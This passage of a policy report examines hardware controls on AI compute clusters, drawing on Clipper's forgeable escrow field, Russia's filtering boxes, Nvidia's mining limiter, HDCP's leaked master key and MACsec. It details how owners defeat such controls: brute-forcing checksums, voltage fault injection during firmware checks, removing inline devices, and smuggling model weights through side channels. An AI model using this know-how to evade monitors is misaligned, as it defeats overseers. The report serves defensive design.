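Some updates replace the cryptography itself. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most devices use to exchange keys and sign messages. NIST completed its plan to replace them in October 2026 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, 2026). The plan deprecates both methods after 2030 at every approved key size, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST will disallow them after 2035, and federal agencies have earlier milestones of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures.

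Weeks later, on December 2, 2026, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that their unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026).

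A FIPS laboratory checks that a module implements an approved algorithm correctly, but doesn't test whether the algorithm is sound. A weakness in the algorithm therefore affects every module that uses it, from Level 1 to Level 4, even though the laboratory's findings are still correct.

Few certified replacements are available. Hurst found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of the two main post-quantum algorithms, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Seventeen were for software and six for hardware security modules, which store keys for servers. None was for a network encryptor, although a manufacturer could build one around the validated software. More modules are coming, but slowly. SafeLogic submitted one with post-quantum algorithms on May 19, 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and it was still in the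 queue 195 days later.

How hard it is to upgrade an encryptor depends on which algorithm has to change. The fast circuits that encrypt each packet typically use AES, which quantum computers threaten much less than they threaten key exchange. Key exchange happens when a connection starts and periodically afterward, often in software on a slower processor, so a software update may be enough to change it. The processor still needs room for the new algorithms. A signature in the strongest version of ML-DSA is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a common elliptic-curve signature, so it doesn't fit in a standard 1,500-byte Ethernet packet. If the packet cipher itself were weak, owners would have to replace any device whose cipher was fixed in its circuits.

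The algorithm that checks updates is the most urgent to replace. A device with an RSA or elliptic-curve key fixed in its hardware will accept any update with a valid signature from that key. An attacker who learns to forge these signatures can install new software, and the manufacturer can't reliably repair the device remotely. The manufacturer has to replace the algorithm while the old signatures are still secure, and some devices don't allow it to be changed.

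During the transition, a device can use hybrid key exchange, which combines an old and a new key exchange so that an attacker has to break both. Ivezic reports that NIST has confirmed a way to validate such combinations under FIPS 140. The argument is the same as for CSfC's two layers, but there is better reason to expect the two algorithms to fail independently, because they rest on unrelated mathematical problems. A software flaw could still defeat both at once if the same program runs them.

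### Could rival states trust the same certificate?

Neither China nor the United States would rely on the other's agencies to certify that an AI control was safe. That rules out Type 1 certification, because the NSA would have to show a rival its classified tests or ask the rival to accept the results without seeing them.

CSfC relies on the same agency, but rival states could copy its use of two suppliers. Each state could certify one of two devices in series without trusting the other state's certificate. This works well for secrecy, because the inner encryptor hides the data from the outer one, but less well for monitors, because each monitor has to read the operator's plaintext.

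FIPS 140-3 has a more neutral basis because its requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. China has its own four-level standard for cryptographic modules and its own testing program. The United States and China would still have to accept each other's laboratories and algorithms, and a rival would consider the US record on this poor. The NSA designed Dual EC, the random number generator that the intruders at Juniper exploited, and NIST included it in a standard. 808bits lists it among the flaws that manufacturers shipped in validated modules.

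Common Criteria comes closest to what rivals would need. About 30 countries, not including China or Russia, have agreed to recognize one another's certificates, and many publish the security targets so that anyone can read the claims. But the agreement covers only evaluations up to EAL2 or against a jointly developed profile, so even allies don't automatically accept each other's judgment at the high assurance levels an AI control would require.

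Rival states could instead write one public security target and have a laboratory on each side examine the complete design. The control would need certificates from both laboratories, and any update would need both approvals. This would protect each side against a weak examination by the other, but a laboratory that found a flaw could keep it secret for its own government to exploit. If each laboratory independently had a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw, both would miss it 9% of the time, but 42% of the time only one would find it and could approve the device without disclosing it. If the device were simple enough for each laboratory to find 99% of flaws, that 42% would fall to about 2%. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to check completely is therefore even more important between rivals than it was inside the US Air Force.

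Replacing an algorithm would test such an arrangement further. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the December weaknesses first, and they are withholding their methods. If a shared control used one of the affected algorithms, the other state would have to either trust its rival's claim and approve an urgent update, or keep using an algorithm that its rival might already know how to break.

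## What changes when the device must constrain its own owner?

The owner of an encryptor wants it to work, and so do the people who guard and maintain it. A device that constrains its owner is held by the party with the most reason to defeat it, and the people who guard and maintain it have no reason to protect it and may help the owner defeat it.

| | Military encryptor | Control that constrains its owner |
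|---|---|---|
| Who has physical access? | Cleared staff, and an enemy only after a theft or capture | The suspected party, at all times |
| Who holds the keys? | The owner's own government | The verifier or the manufacturer, though the device that stores them is in the owner's building |
| Who reports a fault? | The owner, promptly | The owner, who may hide it or invent one |
| Who gains from a bypass? | An outside enemy | The owner |
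| How many copies can an attacker study? | A few stolen or captured ones | As many as the owner has |

On a military base, guards keep the enemy away from the encryptor. At a suspected AI operator's data center, the guards work for the operator and can delay inspectors at the gate. The cleared staff work for the operator too. Unlike John Walker, who betrayed the US Navy, technicians who tampered with an AI control would be following their employer's instructions, and an insider would have to be disloyal to tell the verifier.

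Prompt reporting of compromises disappears too. The Navy wanted to contain the damage from the *Pueblo*'s capture, but an owner who has found a way around a control will keep quiet about it, so the flaw may stay useful for years. The owner also has more devices to practice on than North Korea, which captured two KW-7s. An operator with 100,000 inline devices could take ten apart and report them as ordinary breakdowns.

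An owner's physical access to the device makes new attacks possible. Many chips check the manufacturer's signature on their firmware at startup. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker can replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check, which may make an unprotected chip accept the replacement. The timing is hard to get right, but an owner can try an unlimited number of times.

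### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed an encryption chip called Clipper that would give the public a strong cipher while letting the police decrypt conversations they had permission to wiretap. Two government agencies would each keep half of a key to every chip, an arrangement known as key escrow. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that AT&T was the only company that ever built a full product around the chip, a telephone attachment that cost more than $1,000.

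At the start of each conversation, the sender's chip transmitted a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It had three parts:

- the chip's 32-bit serial number
- the 80-bit key for the conversation, encrypted with a "unit key" unique to that chip
- a 16-bit checksum

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that every chip shared. To listen in, the police would decrypt the field with the family key, read the serial number, and get the two halves of the unit key from the escrow agencies. With the unit key, they could recover the conversation's key.

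To make users send the LEAF, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one. But it didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't verify that the encrypted key inside was genuine. It could only compare the checksum with the conversation's key and the other data it had.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that users could forge the field meant to give police the key, using an unmodified device. The field was 128 bits long and was checked with a 16-bit checksum, so a random string had one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory and had prototype encryption cards from the NSA, had his own card test random strings until it accepted one. At 38 milliseconds per trial, the search took about 42 minutes on average, and 60 cards working together would have needed less than 45 seconds. An honest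 user's chip would accept the forged field, but the police would find no usable key in it.

The delay hardly mattered for stored files and was tolerable for email. Blaze built a working program that encrypted files this way. Callers negotiate a new key for each call and can't search in advance, so the delay made the attack impractical for telephone calls, which he thought were probably the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. If both people wanted to cheat, it was easier for the sender to leave out the LEAF and for the receiver's chip to generate one of its own and accept it.

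One remedy, slowing each check to two seconds, would have noticeably delayed every legitimate call while making the search only about 50 times longer. The NSA's fix made the card reset after ten wrong fields, which raised the search time from 42 minutes to 46, according to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. A longer checksum would have worked far better. At 38 milliseconds a trial, one card would have needed more than five years to try every value of a 32-bit checksum, and about 22 billion years for a 64-bit one. But Blaze warned that enlarging the field would probably mean re-engineering much of the system, and a longer checksum would not have stopped two users who cooperated to cheat.

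An auditor could have detected a forged LEAF more easily than a chip could. The forgery's serial number was random, so if the government had issued a million chips, only about one forgery in 4,300 would have matched a real one. Anyone who intercepted the traffic and had the family key could have spotted the rest. Schneier describes a way to pass even this check. A caller saves the LEAF from a conversation with Bob, reuses the key in a call to Carol, and sends her the saved LEAF. The police would then attribute the call to Bob.

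NIST (1994) replied that key escrow still met its basic objective. The government had accepted from the start that determined users could nullify the access feature. The scheme was also voluntary, so a criminal who distrusted Clipper could have used other encryption. Clipper is therefore good evidence that a device can fail to detect its owner's cheating, but weak evidence about owners who face inspections and penalties.

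### Russia's filtering boxes

Russia requires inline controls on thousands of privately owned networks. Under a 2019 law, internet providers must install filtering hardware known as TSPU, a Russian abbreviation for "technical means of countering threats". The regulator, Roskomnadzor, supplies the boxes for free and advises providers where to put them. It also controls them remotely, so the provider doesn't set the rules even though it owns the link and the building.

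*TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022) was the first detailed study of the boxes. The researchers sent forbidden requests from home internet connections in three Russian cities to their own computers abroad, and compared what left with what arrived. The boxes altered or discarded packets, which showed that traffic passed through them and was not just copied to them.

The boxes were fairly reliable. Xue and colleagues sent 20,000 requests to test each kind of blocking, and between 0% and 2.19% got through. The highest rates came from the provider with one box on the path. At the other two providers, traffic crossed two boxes in a row, and at most 0.27% of requests got through.

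To find boxes elsewhere, the researchers relied on how the boxes handle packets split into fragments. A box accepts a packet in up to 45 fragments and discards it if there are more, whereas Linux by default allows 64. If a computer answered a packet sent in 45 fragments but not one sent in 46, there was probably a box in between. Of about 4 million Russian endpoints, just over 1 million showed this behavior, in 650 networks. The true number is likely higher, since the test misses boxes that see only outgoing traffic. About 70% of the endpoints had a box within two network hops.

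The study's most useful result for AI controls is its comparison of the state's boxes with the old system, in which providers did the blocking themselves. Xue and colleagues tested 10,000 websites that Russia had banned since the start of 2022. Name servers run by the providers, which translate website names into addresses, blocked 1,302 of these sites at Rostelecom and 3,943 at OBIT. The state's boxes blocked the same 9,655 at all three providers. The providers may also have used methods that the comparison didn't cover, but the gap is large. The law had already required providers to block these sites, and enforcement improved sharply once the state controlled the hardware.

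Users and websites could still get around the boxes by exploiting ambiguities, as Ptacek and Newsham had predicted for monitors in general. A connection normally begins when the user's computer sends an opening packet and the website replies with an acknowledgment. If the website replied with an opening packet instead, the box lost track of which side had started the connection and let many blocked sites load, even if the user had no special software.

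### Capacity, routes and penalties

The boxes now cover nearly all Russian traffic, up from 80% in 2023, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*. But some boxes lack the capacity for their links, and when overloaded they switch to a bypass mode that lets traffic through unfiltered, according to the Free Russia Forum's *Russia's Ministry of Digital Development plans to expand the capacity of its filtering equipment* (2026), which cites the newspaper Kommersant.

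The ministry plans to raise total capacity 2.5 times, to 954 Tb/s, by 2030. That implies about 380 Tb/s today, more than 12 times Russia's average traffic in 2024, which the Jamestown Foundation puts at 30 Tb/s. The shortage must therefore be mostly local. Traffic peaks well above its average, some of it crosses two boxes, and one city cannot use another's spare capacity. An AI cluster with a device on every link would have the same problem, because each device must handle its own link's peak.

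The expansion is expensive. CNews' *Компания, отвечающая за блокировки Рунета, готовится к расширению* (2026) reports that the company supplying the boxes is buying servers for 1.31 billion rubles, after sources described Roskomnadzor as short of resources. The federal budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion rubles for filtering, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet censorship* (2026).

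Providers may legally route traffic away from the boxes in some cases. Xue and colleagues found small providers whose traffic went through boxes at a larger company upstream, which the rules allow. In extreme cases, a provider may temporarily take traffic off the system if it notifies the regulator, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet*. These exceptions make it harder to recognize an illegal detour. A proposal described by www1.ru (2025) would require 1,981 operators to disclose their traffic routes.

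Russia backs the hardware with penalties. In 2022 it introduced fines for providers that send traffic around the boxes and made repeated violations by their managers a crime. It also brings administrative cases against providers over SORM, a separate system that lets the security services intercept communications. Kommersant's *За нарушения по реализации СОРМ операторов штрафуют в большинстве случаев* (2026) counted more than 100 such cases since August 2025, most of which ended in fines. By April 2026 the government was also planning much stricter licensing, including a higher financial threshold for new broadband providers, according to OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026).

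This pressure works better on providers than on their customers. Russia began restricting the messaging service Telegram in August 2025, but OSW reports that its user numbers fell only slightly in the first quarter of 2026. *Russia blocked Telegram* (Xynou, 2026) found that many providers were blocking it by March 20. By mid-April the block was almost complete. Customers turn to VPNs, whose encrypted contents the boxes can't read. *Russia to spend $660 million to strengthen its Internet censorship infrastructure* (Tom's Hardware) describes an earlier upgrade plan that aimed to block 96% of VPNs. A provider could lose its license and gains little from helping its customers evade the filter. An AI operator could also lose its license, but it would be the one that wanted the forbidden traffic.

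### Nvidia's limit on mining

In February 2021 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for video games that it had designed to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. The card's driver, the software that operates it, slowed the card when it detected signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

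Within three weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver containing internal development code that switched the limiter off in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating, and cards already sold still accepted it. In May Nvidia began shipping cards that required newer drivers. In August the mining program NBMiner recovered about 70% of the full speed on the new cards, and in May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released software that recovered all of it. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in February 2022 also demanded that it remove the limiter.

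This case is the closest of the three to a control on AI chips, because the limiter had to detect a forbidden computation on a GPU. Detecting Ethereum mining was much easier than detecting a training run, since mining used one public algorithm that miners couldn't change. The limiter still slowed many miners for over a year, which might be enough for a control that only has to delay its owners.

### What can make an owner constraint hold

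Clipper and the mining limiter relied almost entirely on their hardware. No law forbade miners from installing NiceHash's software, and no one inspected their machines. Both products were also meant for a mass market, as was HDCP, the copy protection on video cables. In such a market, one expert can defeat the control for everybody. Blaze predicted in 1994 that people would distribute patches against key escrow over the internet and that installing them would take little skill. Miners later removed Nvidia's limit this way.

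Large AI clusters are easier to police, partly because there are few enough for inspectors to visit every one. Their operators also depend on the chipmaker for firmware, spare parts and the next generation of chips, so the chipmaker could withhold these from anyone who refused an inspection. By contrast, a miner with a working driver never needed to contact Nvidia again. The Russian case suggests that law and remote control can get a rule enforced across close to 2,000 companies, many of which had enforced it badly on their own.

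These advantages have limits. The maker has no leverage over a country that builds its own chips. The law can be enforced against a company whose government wants the rule enforced, but only other states can penalize a government that is itself the suspect. An operator with a billion-dollar cluster, perhaps helped by an intelligence service, could also put far more effort into an attack than any miner did.

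### Covert and overt violators

The hardware's required strength depends on whether the owner is willing to be caught. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, assumes a "covert adversary". This is an operator who has agreed to monitoring and will exploit any gap, but only if the risk of detection is low. Such an operator loses after one detected violation, whereas in ordinary computer security the defender loses after one successful break-in. Each layer of defense therefore needs only a reasonable chance of detecting a violation. If a monthly inspection had a 10% chance of discovering a hidden link, an operator who used the link for a year would have a 72% chance of being caught.

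MIRI's analysis also allows the defenses to leak a few kilobits per second of hidden communication. At 5 kb/s, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to smuggle out. The analysis estimates that the parts for suitable enclosures, jammers and sensors would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. It is based on a three-week literature study and assumes guards, cameras and unannounced inspections that the operator doesn't control. These restore the protections that a military encryptor has, but the verifier's people provide them instead of the owner's.

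It suggests keeping the sensors' exact sensitivity secret, so that the operator can't be sure what they would miss. That would deter cheating, but it conflicts with the operator's need to inspect the verifier's equipment for spying devices.

None of this restrains an overt violator, such as a state that leaves an agreement and expels the inspectors. If removing the inline device and joining the cables took ten minutes per accelerator, 200 technicians working around the clock could remove the controls from 100,000 accelerators in three and a half days. Petrie and Aarne therefore match the hardware to the kind of promise. Evidence of tampering is enough to verify claims about past chip use, because the operator would have to explain it. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. Without one, other states would have a few days' warning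 before the whole cluster was running without controls.

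## What happened to HDCP, the copy protection on video cables?

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen, so that viewers can watch a film but not copy the signal. Intel developed HDCP, and its subsidiary Digital Content Protection LLC licenses it. The master key for version 1 leaked in 2010, which let anyone build a device that decrypts that version, but manufacturers kept buying licenses.

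HDCP is meant to stop copying by the viewer, who owns the player, the screen and the cable. The control is inside the player and the screen, and an inline device on the cable usually belongs to someone trying to defeat the protection.

### The handshake

Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000) defines the first version. Every device has a public 40-bit number, called a selector, and 40 secret keys of 56 bits each. When a player connects to a screen, they go through four steps:

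1. The player sends its selector and a random number, and the screen replies with its own selector. The player checks that the selector has exactly 20 ones and isn't on a list of revoked devices.
2. Each device adds up some of its own secret keys, choosing the positions where the other device's selector has a 1. It keeps only the last 56 bits of the total. If both devices have genuine keys, they get the same total, which becomes their shared secret.
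3. The screen uses the shared secret and the random number to compute a 16-bit response. The player compares it with its own result.
4. The player encrypts the video, with a new key for every frame, and checks the screen again about every two seconds.

The response is as short as the checksum that Blaze forged on the Clipper chip, but guessing it would achieve little, because a screen without the shared secret still couldn't decrypt the picture and would probably fail the next check.

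HDCP also allows devices between the player and the screen, called repeaters. A home theater receiver, for example, decrypts the signal and encrypts it again for the television. A repeater must report the selectors of every device connected behind it so that the player can check them all.

### A master key in a two-by-two table

The two totals match because the licensing authority computes every device's secret keys from one master matrix, a square table of numbers. The real matrix is 40 by 40, but a two-by-two version works in the same way if selectors may contain any number of ones:

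| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 2 |

To make a device's keys, the authority adds together the rows where the device's selector has a 1.

| Device | Public selector | Secret keys |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 1 0 | 3, 5 |
| Television | 1 1 | 8, 7 |

The television's selector has a 1 in both positions, so the player adds both of its keys and gets 3 + 5 = 8. The player's selector has a 1 only in the first position, so the television uses only its first key, which is also 8.

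Suppose an attacker extracts the secret keys from both devices. The player's keys are the first row of the matrix. Subtracting them from the television's keys gives 5 and 2, the second row. The attacker now has the whole matrix and can create a recorder with the selector 0 1 and the keys 5 and 2. When the recorder connects to the player, the player uses its second key and the recorder uses its first. Both get 5, so the player accepts a device that the authority never issued.

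The attacker can also eavesdrop, because the total that the player and television share depends only on the matrix and their selectors, and they send the selectors unencrypted.

### The warning in 2001

The real matrix has 40 rows, so an attacker needs the keys of about 40 devices. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that a desktop computer could then recover the master secret in a few seconds. The selectors have to be independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Forty random selectors met the paper's requirement in 29.5% of trials, but 42 contained a suitable set of 40 in 77.3%, and 50 did in 99.9%. Because selectors are public, an attacker could check them before opening any devices.

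Crosby and colleagues wrote that an attacker could get the keys by taking apart 40 devices, reverse-engineering 40 video programs, or buying a license. The authority sold 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, so a licensee that placed one such order received 250 times as many sets as the attack needed.

HDCP was weak because its designers limited its cost. They wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates and avoided standard public-key methods, which they apparently considered too expensive. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure design would fit in fewer than 30,000 gates. HDCP's method closely resembles one that the cryptographer Rolf Blom published in the 1980s. Blom knew that users could break his method by pooling their keys, so he tried to maximize the number of users needed to do it.

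Other researchers reached the same conclusion. According to IT World Canada (2001), the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said an experienced person could recover the master key in about two weeks. He wouldn't publish his method because he feared prosecution under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that restricts tools for getting around copy protection. *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), found no sign that the published flaws had changed Hollywood's plans.

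### The leak and the end of revocation

On September 13, 2010, somebody posted what looked like the master key on Pastebin. Intel confirmed three days later that the key was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Its tests had shown that device keys derived from the master key worked. Nobody has publicly established who posted it or how they got it. In January 2011 Robert Johnson, one of Crosby's co-authors, and two colleagues at Stony Brook University announced that they had recovered the master key from 41 monitors, so the poster would not have needed help from inside Intel.

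The leak also made revocation useless. The licensor can put a compromised device's selector on a signed list distributed on new discs. Players with that list then refuse to send video to the device. This works against a pirate who has copied one device's keys, but a pirate with the master key can calculate keys for a new selector whenever the old one is banned. About 138 billion selectors have the required 20 ones. Listing them all would take nearly 700 gigabytes and would also ban every genuine device.

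Crosby and colleagues had considered having the authority sign each genuine selector so that nobody could invent new ones, but concluded that this would accomplish very little. An attacker with the master key can copy any real selector and its signature, calculate the matching secret keys, and pass as that device. The licensor could ban the copy only by banning the original as well.

In CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten called HDCP "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned". Intel's spokesman, Tom Waldrop, disagreed, saying that using the leaked key would mean building it into a chip, "a difficult and costly thing to do", according to CBS News' *Intel*. He also said that Intel could take legal action against anyone who sold such a device.

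### A 200-euro interceptor

Waldrop's claim about cost prompted a test in Germany. Tim Güneysu, a professor at Ruhr University Bochum, and Benno Lomb, a final-year student, built an interceptor from a commercial circuit board with an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip used in Pigasus. They implemented all of HDCP's cryptography and the necessary video processing on the board (Lomb and Güneysu, 2011, *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware*). It sat between a Blu-ray player and a screen, decrypted the video, and sent it to an unprotected display without the player or the screen detecting it.

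The attack needed hardware, as Intel had said, but not a custom chip. The parts for the board cost about 200 euros, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011). Güneysu said the aim was to measure what a complete break of HDCP would cost, not to make illegal copies. He thought pirates would have little use for the board because they had simpler methods, but he saw a real threat to government and military systems that relied on HDCP.

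The master key also made it possible to alter the video without decrypting it. bunniestudios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* describes an open-source box that encrypts its own pixels to match the stream and substitutes them for the original ones. The screen can't detect the change, because HDCP encrypts the video but doesn't check whether anyone has altered it. On an AI link, the same omission could let an operator change data on its way to a monitor, so encryption there would need a code that detects alteration, like the one in Weissman and Levin's gateway.

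### Splitters, converters and old televisions

People who wanted unprotected video could buy a ready-made "stripper", a small box that accepts an encrypted signal from a player and outputs it unencrypted. Many strippers are sold as splitters, which send one signal to several screens, or as converters for older equipment.

Some buyers have ordinary reasons to want a device that removes HDCP. A television or projector made before HDCP can't display a protected film, even if its owner bought the film legally. The HDCP license still forbids such a device. Digital Content Protection LLC's *FAQs* explain that a device must keep the content encrypted until it reaches the display and may not convert it to a format without approved protection.

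Digital Content Protection, which licenses HDCP, and the film studio Warner Bros. sued device sellers. An early case targeted Freedom USA, which sold a box that converts HDMI to older analog connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Warner Bros, Intel File DMCA Suit Over HDCP Crack Devices*. They filed the best-known case on December 31, 2015, against LegendSky, a Chinese company that sold devices under the HDFury brand. Their *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) lists 14 devices. The most important was the HDFury Integral, which LegendSky advertised as a way to watch video protected by HDCP 2.2, then the newest version, on screens that didn't support it.

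Pirated 4K copies of shows from Netflix and Amazon had begun to appear that November. The lawsuit suggested that HDFury devices might be involved, but TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sue 4k Content Protection “Stripper”* noted that nobody had shown how the pirates made the copies.

LegendSky replied that the Integral converted the protection to an older version of HDCP instead of removing it, and argued that this was legal. It also countersued for defamation and monopolization. But the plaintiffs alleged in their complaint that when they tested the Integral, it decrypted protected video and sent it on unencrypted. No court decided who was right, because the two sides settled in 2016 and dropped all their claims. The terms were confidential, but LegendSky withdrew several digital-to-analog converters and kept selling the 4K devices at the center of the case, TechRaptor reported.

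A few weeks later, a California seller named Ace Deal settled a similar case on much worse terms. It admitted violating the DMCA, accepted a permanent ban on selling such devices, and agreed to pay $5.25 million, according to TorrentFreak's *4K Content Protection “Stripper” Must Pay $5 Million in Damages* (2016). It had sold 2,078 devices, so the damages came to more than $2,500 per device. TorrentFreak doubted that such a small company would ever pay in full.

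The Integral's later history suggests there is little difference between a legitimate device and a stripper. About two years after the settlement, HDfury's *From the most persecuted to the first ever fully compliant device* announced that the Integral had passed the licensor's compliance tests as a repeater. The company claimed that no other manufacturer's splitter, switch or scaler complied with the rules, because those devices identified themselves as receivers, the final screen in the chain. A device that does this doesn't have to report what is connected behind it. HDfury had a product to promote, but the loophole is real, because the handshake proves only that a device has valid keys, not whether it displays the video or passes it on.

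### HDCP 2 and the position in 2026

In 2008, HDCP 2 replaced the shared matrix with standard cryptography. According to Intel, each receiver has its own RSA key and a certificate signed by the licensor, and the transmitter checks the certificate with the licensor's public key. Extracting one receiver's private key no longer helps to calculate another's. HDCP 2 encrypts the video with AES. Because it supports wireless connections, it also uses a timing check to limit how far away the receiver can be.

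HDCP 2.1 used standard algorithms, but its protocol still had a flaw, which the cryptographer Matthew Green described in *Reposted* (Cryptography Engineering, 2012). The flaw was in "pairing", a shortcut for devices that have connected before. The receiver combined the key they shared with a secret mask, and the transmitter stored the result. Applying the same mask a second time removes it, so an attacker who intercepted the masked key could submit it to the receiver as a new key and get the original back. Version 2.2 fixed this in October 2012 by having the receiver add a random number of its own.

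Old equipment was harder to fix. The licensor approved converters between versions 1 and 2 so that any player could work with any screen. Converting from version 2 to version 1 moves video from strong protection to protection whose master key is public. Version 2 therefore lets a studio mark its most valuable content so that compliant devices won't send it to version 1 equipment. But this depends on every converter enforcing the mark, and LegendSky itself said that the Integral converted HDCP 2.2 to an older version.

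The newest version, 2.3, dates from 2018. It requires stronger protection inside each device, including checks for altered software, according to Synopsys' *Why Large, High-Res Displays Need HDCP 2.3*. In June 2026 it was still the latest version in W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2026), a list edited by Google and Netflix employees that video sites can use when they ask a browser how well a display connection is protected. The registry also includes every version since 1.0, and its rules forbid deleting or deprecating entries, though sites can still require a newer version. As of April 2024, more than 13 years after the leak, the licensor was still selling version 1 keys, at $3,000 for 10,000 sets.

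### A broken lock that companies still paid for

Version 1 failed as a technical barrier. Researchers found the flaw within two years of publication, the master key became public, and an interceptor cost less than many televisions. Piracy is also especially hard for this kind of control to prevent, because once one person with an HDCP stripper has copied a film, millions of others can download it without using an HDCP device.

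HDCP worked much better as a way to control manufacturers. Felten called it "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market", and predicted that the leak would change little. Five years later the licensor had more than 550 licensees. A large television maker could have generated free keys from the leak on Pastebin, but it would have risked a lawsuit and probably its access to premium films to save at most a few cents per device in fees. Waldrop said in Fox News' *HDTV Code Crack Is Real, Intel Confirms* that HDCP "relies on these licensing agreements" to make companies implement it properly.

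The encryption still mattered to this legal strategy because the DMCA protects technological measures, so selling a box that removes one can be illegal even if the buyer never copies anything. The law has survived at least one challenge centered on HDCP. According to Hudson Institute, a federal judge sided with the government against the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that argued the law violated free speech.

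The legal reading explains more of what happened after 2010, but it describes control over companies, not viewers. Even that control was uneven. Ace Deal, in California, lost its business in HDCP strippers and owed millions, while LegendSky, in China, kept its main product. Location may not explain the difference, because the cases differed in other ways, including LegendSky's argument about older versions of HDCP.

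### Keys, lists and converters for AI chips

A control on AI chips has one advantage over HDCP. A single unprotected chip can't carry out a large training run, so an operator would have to defeat the control on thousands of links. A shared master secret would remove that advantage, because an operator could take apart 40 devices, report them as ordinary breakdowns, and then impersonate every device in the fleet.

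Instead, each device could generate its own private key and never reveal it, while the verifier signs the matching public key. An operator who opened 40 devices would have only those 40 identities to misuse. The verifier's signing key would still be valuable, but no device in the operator's building would need to contain it.

Revocation could also be stricter. An HDCP player has to accept screens that don't exist yet, so it can only keep a list of banned ones. A data center has a known inventory, so its devices could reject any identity that isn't on an approved list. At 32 bytes each, 100,000 identities would take up 3.2 megabytes. If the list needed separate approval, somebody who stole the signing key still couldn't get a forged identity accepted. The list also has to stay current. A DVD player that never receives a new disc never receives new revocations. An AI control could stop the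 link if its list became too old, but this would cause an outage whenever genuine updates failed to arrive.

An approved list doesn't solve the problem of converters, because AI clusters may need equipment that legitimately decrypts traffic, such as analyzers for diagnosing faults or adapters for older accelerators. Each of these devices holds valid keys and could be used to strip the encryption from a link. The verifier could issue certificates that state what a device is allowed to do, keep the number of devices that output unencrypted data very small, and inspect where their cables go. It could also set a date after which newer chips won't connect to older versions. That would be easier than with televisions, because AI operators already have reasons to replace old accelerators. But if the rules left no approved way to diagnose a broken link, even operators that weren't hiding a forbidden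 training run would have a reason to buy an unapproved device.

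## Why did link encryption move from separate boxes into network chips?

Link encryption in data centers started in separate boxes and gradually moved into network chips, whereas HDCP's encryption circuits have always been inside the player and the screen. Network chips already receive and send every packet, so adding a cipher to them takes little extra hardware, while a separate box needs its own ports and power and adds delay. The newest AI accelerators encrypt their own links for the same reason, so an independent device on the cable receives only ciphertext.

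### What MACsec does to a frame

MACsec, the IEEE standard for encrypting Ethernet, dates from 2006. An ordinary Ethernet frame starts with two six-byte hardware addresses, one for the destination and one for the source. A two-byte type code and the data follow. MACsec inserts a tag after the addresses and a check value at the end, as the worked examples in Seaman's *MACsec Test Vectors* (2011) show. The standard also allows authentication without encryption, but with encryption turned on, the frame looks like this:

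| Field | Bytes | Readable on the cable? |
|---|---|---|
| Destination and source addresses | 12 | Yes |
| MACsec type code | 2 | Yes |
| Control bits and key number | 1 | Yes |
| Length, for short frames only | 1 | Yes |
| Packet number | 4 | Yes |
| Channel identifier (optional) | 8 | Yes |
| Original type code and data | Same as before | No |
| Check value | 16 | Yes, but only a key holder can verify it |

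MACsec adds 24 bytes to a frame, or 32 with the channel identifier. On a frame with 1,500 bytes of data, 32 bytes use about 2% of the link's capacity. The loss is much larger for the shortest frames. Each one takes as long to send as 116 bytes instead of 84, so the link carries 28% fewer of them.

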